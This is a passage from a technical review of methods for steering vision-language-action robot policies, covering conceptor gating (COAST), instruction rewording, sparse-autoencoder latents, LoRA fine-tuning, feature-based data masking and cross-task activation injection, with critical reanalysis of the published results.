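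In a third kind of test, the robot had to lift an object less than 10 cm or more than 20 cm while carrying it. With the edit, far more rollouts met these limits than without it, and task success stayed high. With clamped neurons, the robot met the upper limit in about 74% of rollouts and never met the lower one. Directly clipping the policy's commands also worked well, so some behaviours don't require editing activations, but clipping can't make a robot prefer one object to another.

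Several other groups take directions from labelled data. *RoboIRS* (2026), for instance, trains a classifier and adds its weights to the residual stream.

### Conceptors

A linear observer moves activations along one direction. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use many directions at once, with the broader aim of making the policy succeed more often. They roll out the policy 15 times per task, record activations in the part of the network that generates actions, and separate the successful rollouts from the failed ones.

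For each group, they compute a conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which the activations vary a lot and shrinks the others:

$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

Here $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and $a$ is a setting called the aperture. The conceptor multiplies an activation's component along a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda / (\lambda + a^{-2})$. With $a = 1$, it keeps 90% of the component along a direction with variance 9 and about 10% along one with variance 0.11.

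They then combine the conceptor for successes, $C_+$, with the one for failures, $C_-$, to favour directions that matter in successes but not in failures:

$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_+^{-1} + (I - C_-)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}$$

If a direction has a factor of 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures, the combined factor is 0.82. If it has 0.9 in both, the combined factor is only 0.10. At run time, the method blends the result with the original activation:

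$$x' = (1-\beta)\,x + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\, x$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the direction specific to successes keeps 95% of its size and the shared one keeps 73%. The gate works by shrinking directions specific to successes less than the rest, and it never enlarges any direction.

Miao and colleagues compared this with two methods that add a vector. The first, contrastive activation addition, uses the difference between the average activations in successes and failures. The second is SAE steering modelled on Khan and colleagues' method. The table gives average success rates, and its COAST figures are for the version that uses the same gate throughout.

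| Policy and benchmark | No edit | Difference of means | SAE | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

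COAST beat the SAE in every row. The average gain over no edit was about 19 points for COAST, 11 for the SAE and 5 for the difference of means. Miao and colleagues report an average gain of over 20 points, which you get by taking the best of three versions of COAST in each row. On a real arm, they tested COAST but not the SAE. Over three tasks with 15 trials each, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by about 40 points on average.

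Miao and colleagues' comparison is the most direct evidence so far on whether an SAE helps, and it is mixed. The SAE did better than the plain difference of means in six of seven rows. But a contrastive latent vector that keeps every latent is just that difference without the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so the advantage probably comes from selecting latents or from tuning, since they chose the best of four steering strengths for the SAE on each task.

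They say the SAE falls short of COAST because it reduces the chosen latents to a single direction and adds reconstruction error. A residual-preserving edit would avoid that error, so a better SAE baseline might close some of the gap.

The size of the gains also depends on the policies. Fully trained VLAs rarely fail on MetaWorld and LIBERO, and the method needs failures to learn from, so Miao and colleagues used checkpoints from early in fine-tuning for these benchmarks. Their π0.5 succeeded in 43% of LIBERO-10 rollouts, compared with about 93% for Jin and colleagues' π0.5. More training might therefore have achieved some of the improvement on these two benchmarks. This problem doesn't affect the RoboCasa results, because GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy were finished models there. They gained 16 and 13 points, respectively. The main comparison has no control with an arbitrary gate of similar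 strength, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the particular directions.

Some gates also worked on tasks they weren't made for. A gate fitted to the task of putting a mug in a microwave raised success on another LIBERO task by 80 points. Miao and colleagues chose the best source for each task after seeing the results, so that gain is an upper limit. Across all pairs of tasks, gates tended to transfer better when the two tasks had similar failures (correlations of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa).

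An operator can use COAST to make a robot better at a task, but not to make it open its gripper or choose the mug. SAE latents are supposed to offer that more specific control. In principle, one could build a gate from rollouts that differ in a behaviour instead of in success, but Miao and colleagues tested only gates based on success.

### Rewording the instruction

The simplest way to steer a VLA is to change its instruction. Häon and colleagues found that this had less effect than their edit, while Jin and colleagues found the opposite. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests, the prompt helped on three tasks and hurt on one.

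Watts and Cui (2026) offer a good explanation for such contradictory results in *Rephrase Before You Act*: a policy's success depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". Even a π0 model trained on varied phrasings did 39 points better with "pepsi" than with "soda". A test with one or two prompts is therefore weak evidence of what prompting can do.

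Watts and Cui based a method on this weakness. They had a language model write many versions of the instructions for a set of training tasks. They scored each version by rollouts if a simulator was available, and otherwise by how well the policy's gripper commands matched recorded ones. Another language model condensed the scores into 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never writing "dish". At run time, a model uses these rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot moves.

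They tested the rules on 12 SimplerEnv tasks that were not used to write them, with 24 layouts each. Some of the instructions came from 37 people who watched a video of the task and described it in their own words. The rules raised the frozen π0's success rate by 16% to 27%, depending on the type of instruction and the model that rewrote it. These gains are relative to a baseline of about 25%, so the absolute gain is 4 to 6.5 percentage points.

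Part of the gain comes from rewriting the instruction, even without the rules. On ordinary requests, the rules gave only 5% to 11% more success than a model that rewrote the instruction without them, but on deliberately convoluted requests they gave 23% to 29% more. Success with the rules was still only about 28% to 31%, compared with 36% for the benchmark's own wording, although the 36% was measured with a single phrase per task.

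The method also raised π0.5's success rate from 93.6% to 97.8% on LIBERO tasks from the policy's fine-tuning data. It made no difference on other LIBERO tasks. All these tests were in simulation.

Searching for the best wording of each task had a much larger effect than applying general rules. π0's success rate was normally 21 points lower on tasks with unfamiliar object names than on other tasks. Using the best wording for each task reduced the gap to 3 points. *VLA Grounder* (2026) automates this kind of search by using reinforcement learning to train a language model to translate instructions into commands that a frozen policy follows well. The gains were smaller in scenes with several distracting objects, because better wording can't correct poor grasping.

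Soft prompts fall between rewording the instruction and editing activations. The researcher inserts vectors among those for the words and trains them on demonstrations, so they needn't correspond to real words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) tried this on a frozen π0.5 with ten demonstrations per task. The prompt helped a lot on two tasks where the policy had succeeded 5% of the time, but it lowered success on a third where the policy had succeeded 30% of the time. COAST also improved success most where the policy was weakest, so a method's gains on a struggling policy may not carry over to a competent one.

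### Sparse autoencoders and simple baselines in language models

Researchers have compared steering methods much more thoroughly on language models than on robot policies, since a language model test takes seconds and doesn't require a robot. In the best-known comparison, the *AxBench* benchmark (2025), simple baselines did better than SAEs at steering a model to work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction.

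The SAEs' poor results may be partly due to badly chosen latents. Arad and colleagues argue for choosing latents by their effect on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) revisit AxBench in *Steering LLMs?* and report that SAEs can come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents.

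This keeps SAEs viable as a steering tool, but it gives up part of their appeal, which is that they find directions without labels. If choosing the right latent takes labelled examples, a researcher could use the same examples to fit a linear observer or compute a difference of means instead of training an SAE. The SAE would still have an advantage if its latents needed fewer labels, worked in more situations or had fewer side effects, so experiments should measure all three.

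Jørgensen and Hansen also find that steering may not need a very sparse code. This would help in robotics, because Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 works much better on an SAE's reconstructions when more latents can be active.

It isn't clear how far these results from language models apply to robots. An answer can still get a reasonable score if it mentions the right concept a little awkwardly, but a slightly awkward grasp can make a robot drop a cup. Each edit also affects the robot's next input, because it changes what the robot does. The results are mainly a reason to run the same comparisons on robots rather than assume that SAEs are better.

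### The comparisons on robots

Only a few experiments have compared SAE latents with other directions in the same robot policy. The largest comparison, by Miao and colleagues, measures overall success rather than control over a chosen behaviour.

Jin and colleagues compared equal-sized edits in π0.5's action expert. Suppressing an SAE latent reduced the success rate to 77%, while edits along two other directions did less damage. Using the difference between average activations near events and elsewhere, which takes no training to compute, reduced success to 90.5%. Using a direction from independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent directions, reduced it to 84%. These results show that the policy is sensitive to the direction the SAE found, but not that this direction is better for steering, since all of these edits made the robot worse.

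Important comparisons are missing for behaviours that an operator might want to command, such as which object to pick or how to grasp it. Nobody has tested an SAE latent against a linear observer on the same behaviour, even though Swann co-wrote both the SAE study of π0.5 and the linear-observer study. Nobody has compared SAE latents with clamped neurons or with the best of a few dozen wordings of the instruction, either. The MolmoAct2 experiment came closest, but its closed-loop trials compared SAEs only with BSFs.

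Current evidence favours trying a linear observer first if a researcher knows which behaviour they want and can label 50 rollouts. It takes fewer resources than an SAE, adjusts its steering strength automatically, and has reversed a strong preference on a real robot. The stronger reason to use an SAE is to find features that nobody thought to label, such as the latent that makes π0.5 act as though it were already carrying an object.

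A fair test would not be hard to set up. Researchers could take a policy that reliably fetches the object it is told to and try to redirect it to a different object, using in turn an SAE latent, a linear observer, a difference of means and the full activation from the instruction to fetch that object. All four methods should use the same labelled rollouts and the same layer, with each edit's strength tuned on separate scenes. The researchers would count how often the robot picks the intended object and finishes the task, in new scenes and with objects not used to build or tune any of the methods.

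## Latent edits compared with fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, further training on new examples can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the model's matrices. It replaces a matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, a correction of rank 32 has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about a million in $W$. After training, the researcher can add $BA$ to $W$ once and for all, and the model then runs as fast as it did before.

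Latent edits may replace a further round of fine-tuning, but not the training that made the policy competent on the robot. Researchers often present steering as a way to change a robot's behaviour without fine-tuning, and it does leave the policy's weights unchanged. However, editing SAE latents requires training an SAE, and the policy has usually been fine-tuned already. Swann and colleagues steered a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO. Häon and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both fine-tuned their policies before steering real robots. Miao and colleagues steered a real arm without demonstrations of the three test tasks, but their policy was a version of π0.5 already adapted to DROID.

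### What each method changes

Suppose a layer computes its contribution to the residual stream as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the input to its last matrix and $b$ is a constant vector called the bias. Adding a latent's direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$Wh + b + \alpha d = Wh + (b + \alpha d)$$

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output is therefore equivalent to changing the layer's bias, which is a very small change to the weights. If the layer has no bias, a researcher can add one. The two are equivalent only when the edit applies at every token position and every step. An edit to a single noun, or one that starts at the tenth step, also needs a rule for when to apply it.

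Storing the edit as a bias could also save time, because software would not have to interrupt the model to insert it. Miao and colleagues timed π0.5 on an Nvidia B200, and a call to the policy took 127 milliseconds without steering and 157 with an SAE vector. Their other steering methods added almost the same delay, which they attribute to the interruption. Adding the vector takes almost no time.

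Scaling a latent is closer to LoRA. While latent $i$ is active, its value is a linear reading of the stream, $z_i = w_i^\top x + c_i$ (leaving out any normalisation), so the edit is

$$x' = x + (\alpha - 1)(w_i^\top x + c_i)\,d_i$$

The direction of the push is fixed, and its strength depends on the input. A LoRA correction of rank 1 has the same form. Its $B$ is a single column $p$ and its $A$ a single row $a^\top$, so the matrix's output becomes

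$$W'h = Wh + (a^\top h)\,p$$

The latent still differs from LoRA in that it depends on the whole stream, while the LoRA correction depends only on the input to one matrix. The latent also has a threshold. With the reading vector $a = (2, 0)$, the LoRA correction pushes by 2 for the input $(1, 3)$ and by −2 for $(-1, 3)$. A latent with the same reading vector and a ReLU would output 2 for the first input but 0 for the second, so scaling it would have no effect on the second.

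LoRA makes many such corrections at once. Miao and colleagues used rank 32 for every attention and feed-forward matrix in π0.5's action expert, which has 18 layers. This gives thousands of pairs of readings and pushes, and training adjusts them together to reproduce the recorded actions. Some of them change which parts of the input the model attends to. An edit at one layer can influence this only indirectly.

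Steering a model and changing its weights can be very similar, as a recent case from language models shows. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient-based training. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Takehi and colleagues present this as a new way of programming neural networks.

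To reduce a small model's tendency to repeat itself endlessly, Astra generated short texts with and without repetition, computed a direction that separated them, and changed matrices that write the feed-forward output. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that this edit is equivalent to activation steering. The changed matrices push the activations along that fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, as in a rank-1 correction. The edit could work even better as a hybrid of steering and training, in which Wang and colleagues kept the direction fixed and trained the vector that sets the strength.

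The size of the gain is somewhat misleading. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44% to 52% with its long-form "thinking" mode switched off, which is the default. The edit seems to have removed an obstacle rather than taught the model any mathematics. On a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

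How researchers choose the values in an edit distinguishes steering from fine-tuning better than the form of the edit does. Fine-tuning adjusts the values until the model produces the desired outputs. An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so the researcher has to hope that one of its directions will produce those outputs.

### A comparison with the same rollouts

In their tests of COAST, Miao and colleagues also compared SAE steering with LoRA. For each task, they trained a LoRA correction to imitate only the policy's own successful attempts. For the SAE vector, they used both successes and failures and trained a new SAE for each task.

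| Policy and benchmark | Change with LoRA | Change with SAE vector |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, MetaWorld | −16 points | +8 points |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | +5 | +8 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | −3 | +17 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | −3 | +15 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | −9 | +9 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | −9 | +10 |

LoRA made the policy worse in five of six cases. Miao and colleagues blame overfitting, since they collected only 15 attempts per task (30 according to the appendix), and only one or two of those succeeded on the hardest tasks. In early trials with a trainable image encoder, success on one task fell from 83% to zero, so they froze the encoder and stopped training after 200 steps.

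This is good evidence that a few labelled attempts can be more useful for steering than for training, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The LoRA policy was trained only on its own successes, with no new demonstrations. Ordinary fine-tuning on human demonstrations works far better. The π0.5 checkpoint in the LIBERO-10 row had been trained for only 2,000 of its planned 30,000 steps, and even after gaining 17 points from the SAE vector, it performed far worse than the more fully trained π0.5 that Jin and colleagues used.

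The SAE also had a scoring advantage, because Miao and colleagues used the same rollouts to choose the best of its four steering strengths and to score it, while LoRA had a single fixed recipe. If none of the four strengths had any effect on a task with a 50% success rate, the best of them would still score about 9 points too high on average with 30 independent rollouts per strength, and about 13 points too high with 15. Nearly all the SAE results for single tasks are multiples of 1/15 or 1/16, which suggests about 15 rollouts per strength. The actual inflation was probably smaller, since Miao and colleagues also chose from four strengths for the difference-of-means vector, which gained less than half as much as the SAE.

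The comparison also measures overall success rather than control over a chosen behaviour. A more relevant comparison would fine-tune one copy of a policy to fetch the banana when told to fetch the apple, and steer another copy to do the same.

### The argument for replacing fine-tuning

For latent edits to replace fine-tuning for some behaviour, five things have to be true:

1. The policy has a latent, or a small set of them, for the behaviour, and researchers can find it.
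2. Editing it produces the behaviour.
3. The rest of the robot's competence survives the edit.
4. The edit works in scenes and tasks that the researchers did not use to find it.
5. All this costs less than fine-tuning.

An SAE can describe only what the policy already computes. If a policy has never learned to unscrew a lid, there may be no latent to amplify, whereas fine-tuning on demonstrations could teach it. However, a policy can be closer to a skill than its success rate suggests. Miao and colleagues took four MetaWorld tasks on which π0-FAST had failed all 16 attempts, and suppressed the directions typical of those failures. Success rose to 38% on one task, turning a dial. It rose to 12% (two successes) and 6% (one success) on two others, and stayed at zero on the fourth. These are the best results from a sweep of settings, and the method did not use an SAE, but the dial result suggests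 that the policy already had most of what it needed for that task. Filtered fine-tuning could not have started on these tasks, because there were no successes to imitate.

Finding a latent for a behaviour does not guarantee that editing it will produce that behaviour. The clearest example is Jin and colleagues' failure to produce a lift. The best counterexample is object choice, where SAE edits usually sent MolmoAct2 to the intended object. Fine-tuning does not depend on finding a latent that works, because it trains the policy on the actions themselves.

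Both methods can have side effects. Nobody has tested a steered policy on a broad set of unrelated tasks, so the tasks completed in the redirection experiment are the main evidence that an edit can avoid them. The LoRA results above show that careless fine-tuning can also do considerable damage. An operator can switch steering off at will, and can do the same with a LoRA correction kept separate from the original weights. Steering is more convenient when the edit has to change during a task.

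Research on language models gives some reason to think that weight changes transfer better than activation edits. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model twice, once towards a behaviour and once towards its opposite, and subtracting one weight change from the other. The resulting direction in weight space often generalised further than activation steering did. Whether this holds for robots is an open question. The MolmoAct2 edits worked in new layouts, but each was specific to one pair of objects. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of demonstrations can also produce a policy that fails when the scene changes.

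#### Counting the costs

The compute needed for an SAE varies widely. Miao and colleagues used about one GPU-hour per SAE, with activations from a handful of rollouts. According to *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers*, Jin and colleagues used a few hundred simulated rollouts per SAE. At one to two minutes each, 300 rollouts take 5 to 10 hours of GPU time before SAE training begins. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* trained its own featurizers with ten passes over 52 million activations, using one H200 GPU per featurizer.

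Fine-tuning runs vary just as much in size. For the data-masking experiment described below, the same researchers trained each version of π0.5 on 32 H100 GPUs for 25,000 steps, with 1,024 examples per step. Miao and colleagues' LoRA runs took 200 steps with 8 examples each, and this small total of 1,600 examples is partly why they worked so badly. Fine-tuning on new demonstrations also requires people to record them, whereas an SAE can be trained on the policy's own rollouts or old recordings.

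An SAE becomes a better bargain if researchers can use it for many behaviours. Let $F$ be the cost of training it, $s$ the cost of finding and testing an edit for one behaviour, and $l$ the cost of fine-tuning for one behaviour. For $n$ behaviours, the SAE is cheaper if

$$F + ns < nl, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n > \frac{F}{l - s}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that training the SAE takes $F = 10$ GPU-hours, finding each edit takes $s = 1$, and fine-tuning for each behaviour takes $l = 3$. The SAE then uses less total compute than fine-tuning from the sixth behaviour on. If finding an edit takes as much compute as fine-tuning, the SAE never saves any. Miao and colleagues trained a separate SAE for every task, which gives up the advantage of reusing one. The MolmoAct2 researchers shared one featurizer across all object pairs, but had to search again for every pair and direction, so $s$ may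 not be small. Neither team reports how much compute a search takes, which is the figure most needed to judge whether editing saves compute.

The argument for latent edits is therefore most plausible when an operator expects to choose many times between behaviours the policy can already perform. It is weakest for new skills. There is also little reason to train an SAE for a single behaviour that has good demonstrations.

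### Using a feature to choose the training data

A feature can also help with fine-tuning. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes using a feature to find the data in a dataset that teaches a particular behaviour, then training a policy without that data.

The behaviour was recovery from a failed grasp, when the gripper closes on nothing and has to reopen and try again. The researchers labelled 81 moments of recovery and 25 successful grasps in their own recordings of a real robot. They then found a feature in layer 9 of π0.5 that was active in 56 of the 81 recoveries and none of the successful grasps. The feature is a three-dimensional BSF block, not an SAE latent. Across DROID, it flagged recovery events in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes. The median event lasted 1.1 seconds.

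The base version of π0.5 was fine-tuned on DROID with the flagged events masked, so the training loss ignored every action chunk that overlapped with one. This removed 1.38% of the action tokens from the loss and left the images and the rest of each episode in place. For comparison, about as much data was masked using three other selection methods, which were a difference of means, a nearest-neighbour search for the recordings most similar to the labelled recoveries, and an estimate of which training examples had most influence on recovery actions.

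To test recovery, the researchers closed the robot's gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long it took to reopen. They also ran ordinary pick-and-place trials.

| How they chose what to mask | Time to reopen | Success in ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 3.13 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Difference of means | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Estimated influence | 5.74 s | 100% |
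| BSF feature | 12.93 s | 100% |

Masking by the feature delayed reopening far more than any other selection, and the robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. The October 2026 paper reports two conflicting results for the delay, so its size is uncertain, though the effect is large in both. The table of results, based on 15 trials per policy, gives a fourfold increase from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds. The text mentions five trials per method and gives a sevenfold increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds. The text may describe an earlier round of tests.

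The abstract's claim that the behaviour was "removed" is too strong, because the measurements show only a delay. All the policies were trained with the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the reopening time would vary between runs with the same masking. The perfect success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because a robot needs to recover only when a grasp fails, and the ordinary trials did not provoke failures. A policy that takes 13 seconds to respond to an empty gripper would probably do worse on slippery or awkward objects.

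Still, this use of features avoids the weakest step in the replacement argument. The feature only has to detect the behaviour in recordings, so it doesn't matter whether pushing the stream along its directions would do anything sensible. The method requires a full fine-tuning run, but after that the robot runs without any edit. The paper reports no test of whether turning the same feature down at run time delays reopening as much, which would compare the two routes on a single behaviour. It also doesn't try the method with an SAE latent, so the result doesn't show that a block was necessary.

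### What fine-tuning does to the latents

Fine-tuning also affects latent editing, because it changes the activations that an SAE is later trained to reconstruct. If it makes them more specific to the training scenes, fewer latents will be worth editing. Swann and colleagues checked for this by training SAEs on π0.5 at several points during fine-tuning on DROID. They measured how general the latents were with the same classifier that had sorted latents into general and memorised ones.

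As fine-tuning continued, the average latent was active in a smaller share of episodes and stayed active for longer each time, which both suggest memorisation. The median probability that a latent was general fell from 0.190 after 10,000 steps to 0.181 after 30,000, and was 0.179 after 60,000 and 0.181 after 90,000.

They also examined a policy trained with knowledge insulation, a method meant to stop fine-tuning from degrading the backbone's knowledge of objects and language. Normally, gradients from the action expert's errors flow back through the attention into the backbone and change its weights. Knowledge insulation blocks these gradients, while the expert still learns continuous control. The median for this policy was 0.206.

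Swann and colleagues say that the results "weakly" support their measures as a sign of generality, and even that may overstate the support. The classifier's published coefficients allow a rough check of the size of these changes. If nothing else changed, a latent's score would fall from 0.190 to 0.179 if it were active in 3% fewer of all episodes, and rise from 0.181 to 0.206 if it were active in 7% more. Almost all of the decline also happened before step 30,000. Only one policy was insulated, and it started from a different initialisation, so insulation may not have caused the difference.

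The median is also the wrong measure for steering. About 95% of the latents at this layer count as memorised when π0.5 is fine-tuned on DROID, so the median describes a typical memorised latent. Steering depends on how many latents are clearly general and whether editing them works in new scenes. A direct test would fine-tune the same policy with and without knowledge insulation, pick latents from both versions by the same rule, and compare how well the edits transfer.

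## Limits of editing activations while a robot acts

Activation patching overwrites a whole activation instead of a few latents, so it shows how much an edit at a given layer could change the robot's behavior. Grant and colleagues patched in activations from a different task throughout entire rollouts, and the robot usually abandoned its own task. They concluded that the activations encode a path to fixed coordinates rather than a concept of the task. The experiments show how strongly a late edit can affect the arm's movement, but they are poor evidence for that conclusion.

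### Cross-task injection

Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations at every step while it completed task A. They then ran the policy on task B, with B's scene and instruction, and replaced its activations at each step with those from the same step of A. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. If the recording ended before the rollout did, the policy continued without edits.

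To see whose path the arm followed, they compared each action $a_t$ with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

A difference of at most 0.05 in either direction counts as a tie. The override rate is the share of the remaining cases that favour A:

$$\text{override rate} = P\big(\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big)$$

For example, suppose A's action points right, $(1, 0)$, and B's points forward, $(0, 1)$. An action of $(0.8, 0.6)$ gives a difference of 0.2 and counts for A, although it is 37 degrees away from A's direction. An action of $(0.72, 0.69)$ gives a difference of 0.03, which counts as a tie.

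| Policy | Rollouts | Completed task B | Override rate | With ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

Ties hardly matter for π0.5, but they make up 60% of X-VLA's steps, so its 99.8% describes only the other 40%. The last column is also not quite comparable between policies, because for X-VLA and GR00T it compares the hand's velocity instead of the action and covers somewhat fewer rollouts.

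A policy unaffected by the injection should score close to 0%, and one that moves at random should score about 50%. Injecting random vectors of the same length into π0.5 gave 45.5% over 200 rollouts. The rates for SmolVLA and GR00T could therefore reflect general disruption as much as a weaker version of the effect in π0.5. SmolVLA's 52.1% is also an average of two different experiments, 78.6% for injecting into its action expert and 25.6% for injecting into its language backbone. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% on the Goal suite to 33.3% on the longer tasks of LIBERO-10.

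Even a high override rate doesn't show that the arm followed A's path. Grant and colleagues shuffled the order of the recorded steps, and π0.5 still scored 87% in one experiment and 70% to 83% in others. They also compared the shapes of the paths directly, allowing for differences in timing. The arm's path was closer to A's than to B's in 87% of 338 rollouts, but in only 11 of 24 on LIBERO-10.

The results on a real robot are easier to interpret. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks with a UR10e, an industrial arm. They then took two of these tasks and injected activations from one while instructing the arm to do the other. When instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl but given activations from stacking blocks, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 rollouts. When the tasks were swapped, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26 rollouts. In the other eight, it reached for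 the toy, failed to grasp it and then went elsewhere. The arm never did the task it wasn't instructed to do in 49 rollouts without injection, and did it once in 48 rollouts with random vectors.

When the object was moved 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 rollouts, closed its gripper there and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up instead. A shift of about one centimetre was enough to make a grasp fail.

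### Playback of a recorded movement

The arm's behaviour in the last test follows from where the injection took place. After the expert's last layer, only a fixed readout remains, which turns the activations into the shift that flow matching applies to the noisy action. Overwriting the last layer at every position fixes this shift, whatever the cameras see. If $v_k^A$ are the ten shifts from the recording and $\epsilon_A$ is the noise it started from, the recorded and injected actions are

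$$a^A = \epsilon_A + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^A, \qquad a = \epsilon_B + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} v_k^A = a^A + (\epsilon_B - \epsilon_A)$$

Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that the policy outputs A's recorded action exactly when it starts from the same noise. They reused the noise on the real arm but not in the main simulated experiments, where the leftover noise can be larger than the action. In two draws, it shifted an action of length 1.03 by 2.18 and 3.73.

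So the real arm was playing back recorded commands, and the live images could not influence where it went. Overwriting the last layer like this would produce the same behavior even in a policy with a perfect concept of a soft toy. Grant and colleagues also found that the override rate stayed at 100% when they fine-tuned π0.5 on a tenth of the usual data, as expected if the injection is a playback.

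The coordinates may not be absolute. In simulation, π0.5's commands are displacements of the hand, so a playback that starts 10 cm further left should end about 10 cm further left. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try shifting the whole scene, which would distinguish absolute positions from relative ones. Most of the simulated evidence for π0.5 also seems to come from the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, so A's object is usually near its recorded position.

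Injecting activations at an earlier layer doesn't automatically solve the problem. OpenVLA-OFT processes images, words and actions in a single stream, so replacing the whole stream at the first layer would be much like showing the policy the camera images from A. An edit that tests for a concept has to change the goal while leaving the policy free to use the current image.

Grant and colleagues report an experiment closer to this in an appendix. They replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length and edited the backbone's activations only at the instruction's positions. Each edit was meant to restore one of the ten tasks in the Goal suite.

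| Condition | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler, full activations from the true instruction | 137 of 150 |
| Filler, one added direction at layer 2 | 113 of 150 |
| Filler, random direction of the same length | 6 of 150 |
| Filler, edit for another task | 2 of 150 |

One direction near the start of the backbone was enough to select a task, but the policy still had to control how the robot found and handled the objects. Edits at layers 9 and 13 had failed in a pilot, so the result depends heavily on the layer edited. Grant and colleagues also built a direction from 32 SAE latents at layer 5. It restored the task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 74 for the ordinary dense direction at that layer, a difference that could be due to chance.

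Late activations in these policies seem to be close to motor commands, while early ones can carry a goal that the policy then applies to the scene. In MolmoAct2, for example, editing the noun early in the network sent the robot to a different object. The researchers placed the objects at random in every trial, so the edit could not have played back a fixed motion.

The policies still often fail when objects start in new places. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark with systematically changed scenes. It succeeded 92.8% of the time when only the wording of the instruction changed, but 9.2% when the objects' starting positions changed. GR00T N1.5 never succeeded with changed positions. Grant and colleagues also report a LIBERO-10 task on which π0.5 failed from every layout in one set of 25 starting layouts but succeeded from 23 of 25 in the next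 set. These failures are much stronger evidence than the injections that the policies depend on familiar positions. They also limit what an edit can achieve, because even a perfect edit to the goal would leave π0.5 with the same difficulty it has when given a correct instruction. The dependence is not total, though, since the unedited policy on the UR10e did reach for the displaced object.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

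An edit to the instruction's representation can only matter if the policy uses the instruction. Grant and colleagues tested this by leaving the instruction empty:

| Policy | Object suite, correct instruction | Object suite, empty | Goal suite, correct instruction | Goal suite, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
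| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 89% | 0% | – | – |

In the Object suite, the task is largely clear from the scene, and four of the five policies often completed it without an instruction. In the Goal suite, where one scene allows ten tasks, they mostly failed without one. A simple classifier could still identify the type of instruction from late activations with over 99% accuracy in every policy. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policies encode the instruction but use it only when the scene does not determine the goal.

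This is a fair summary of OpenVLA-OFT, but too strong for the other models. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate on the Object suite fell by about two thirds, and SmolVLA failed all 500 rollouts. But on the easy tasks of another benchmark, MetaWorld, SmolVLA succeeded 82% of the time without an instruction and 85% with one. How much the instruction matters seems to depend on the training data as well as the architecture.

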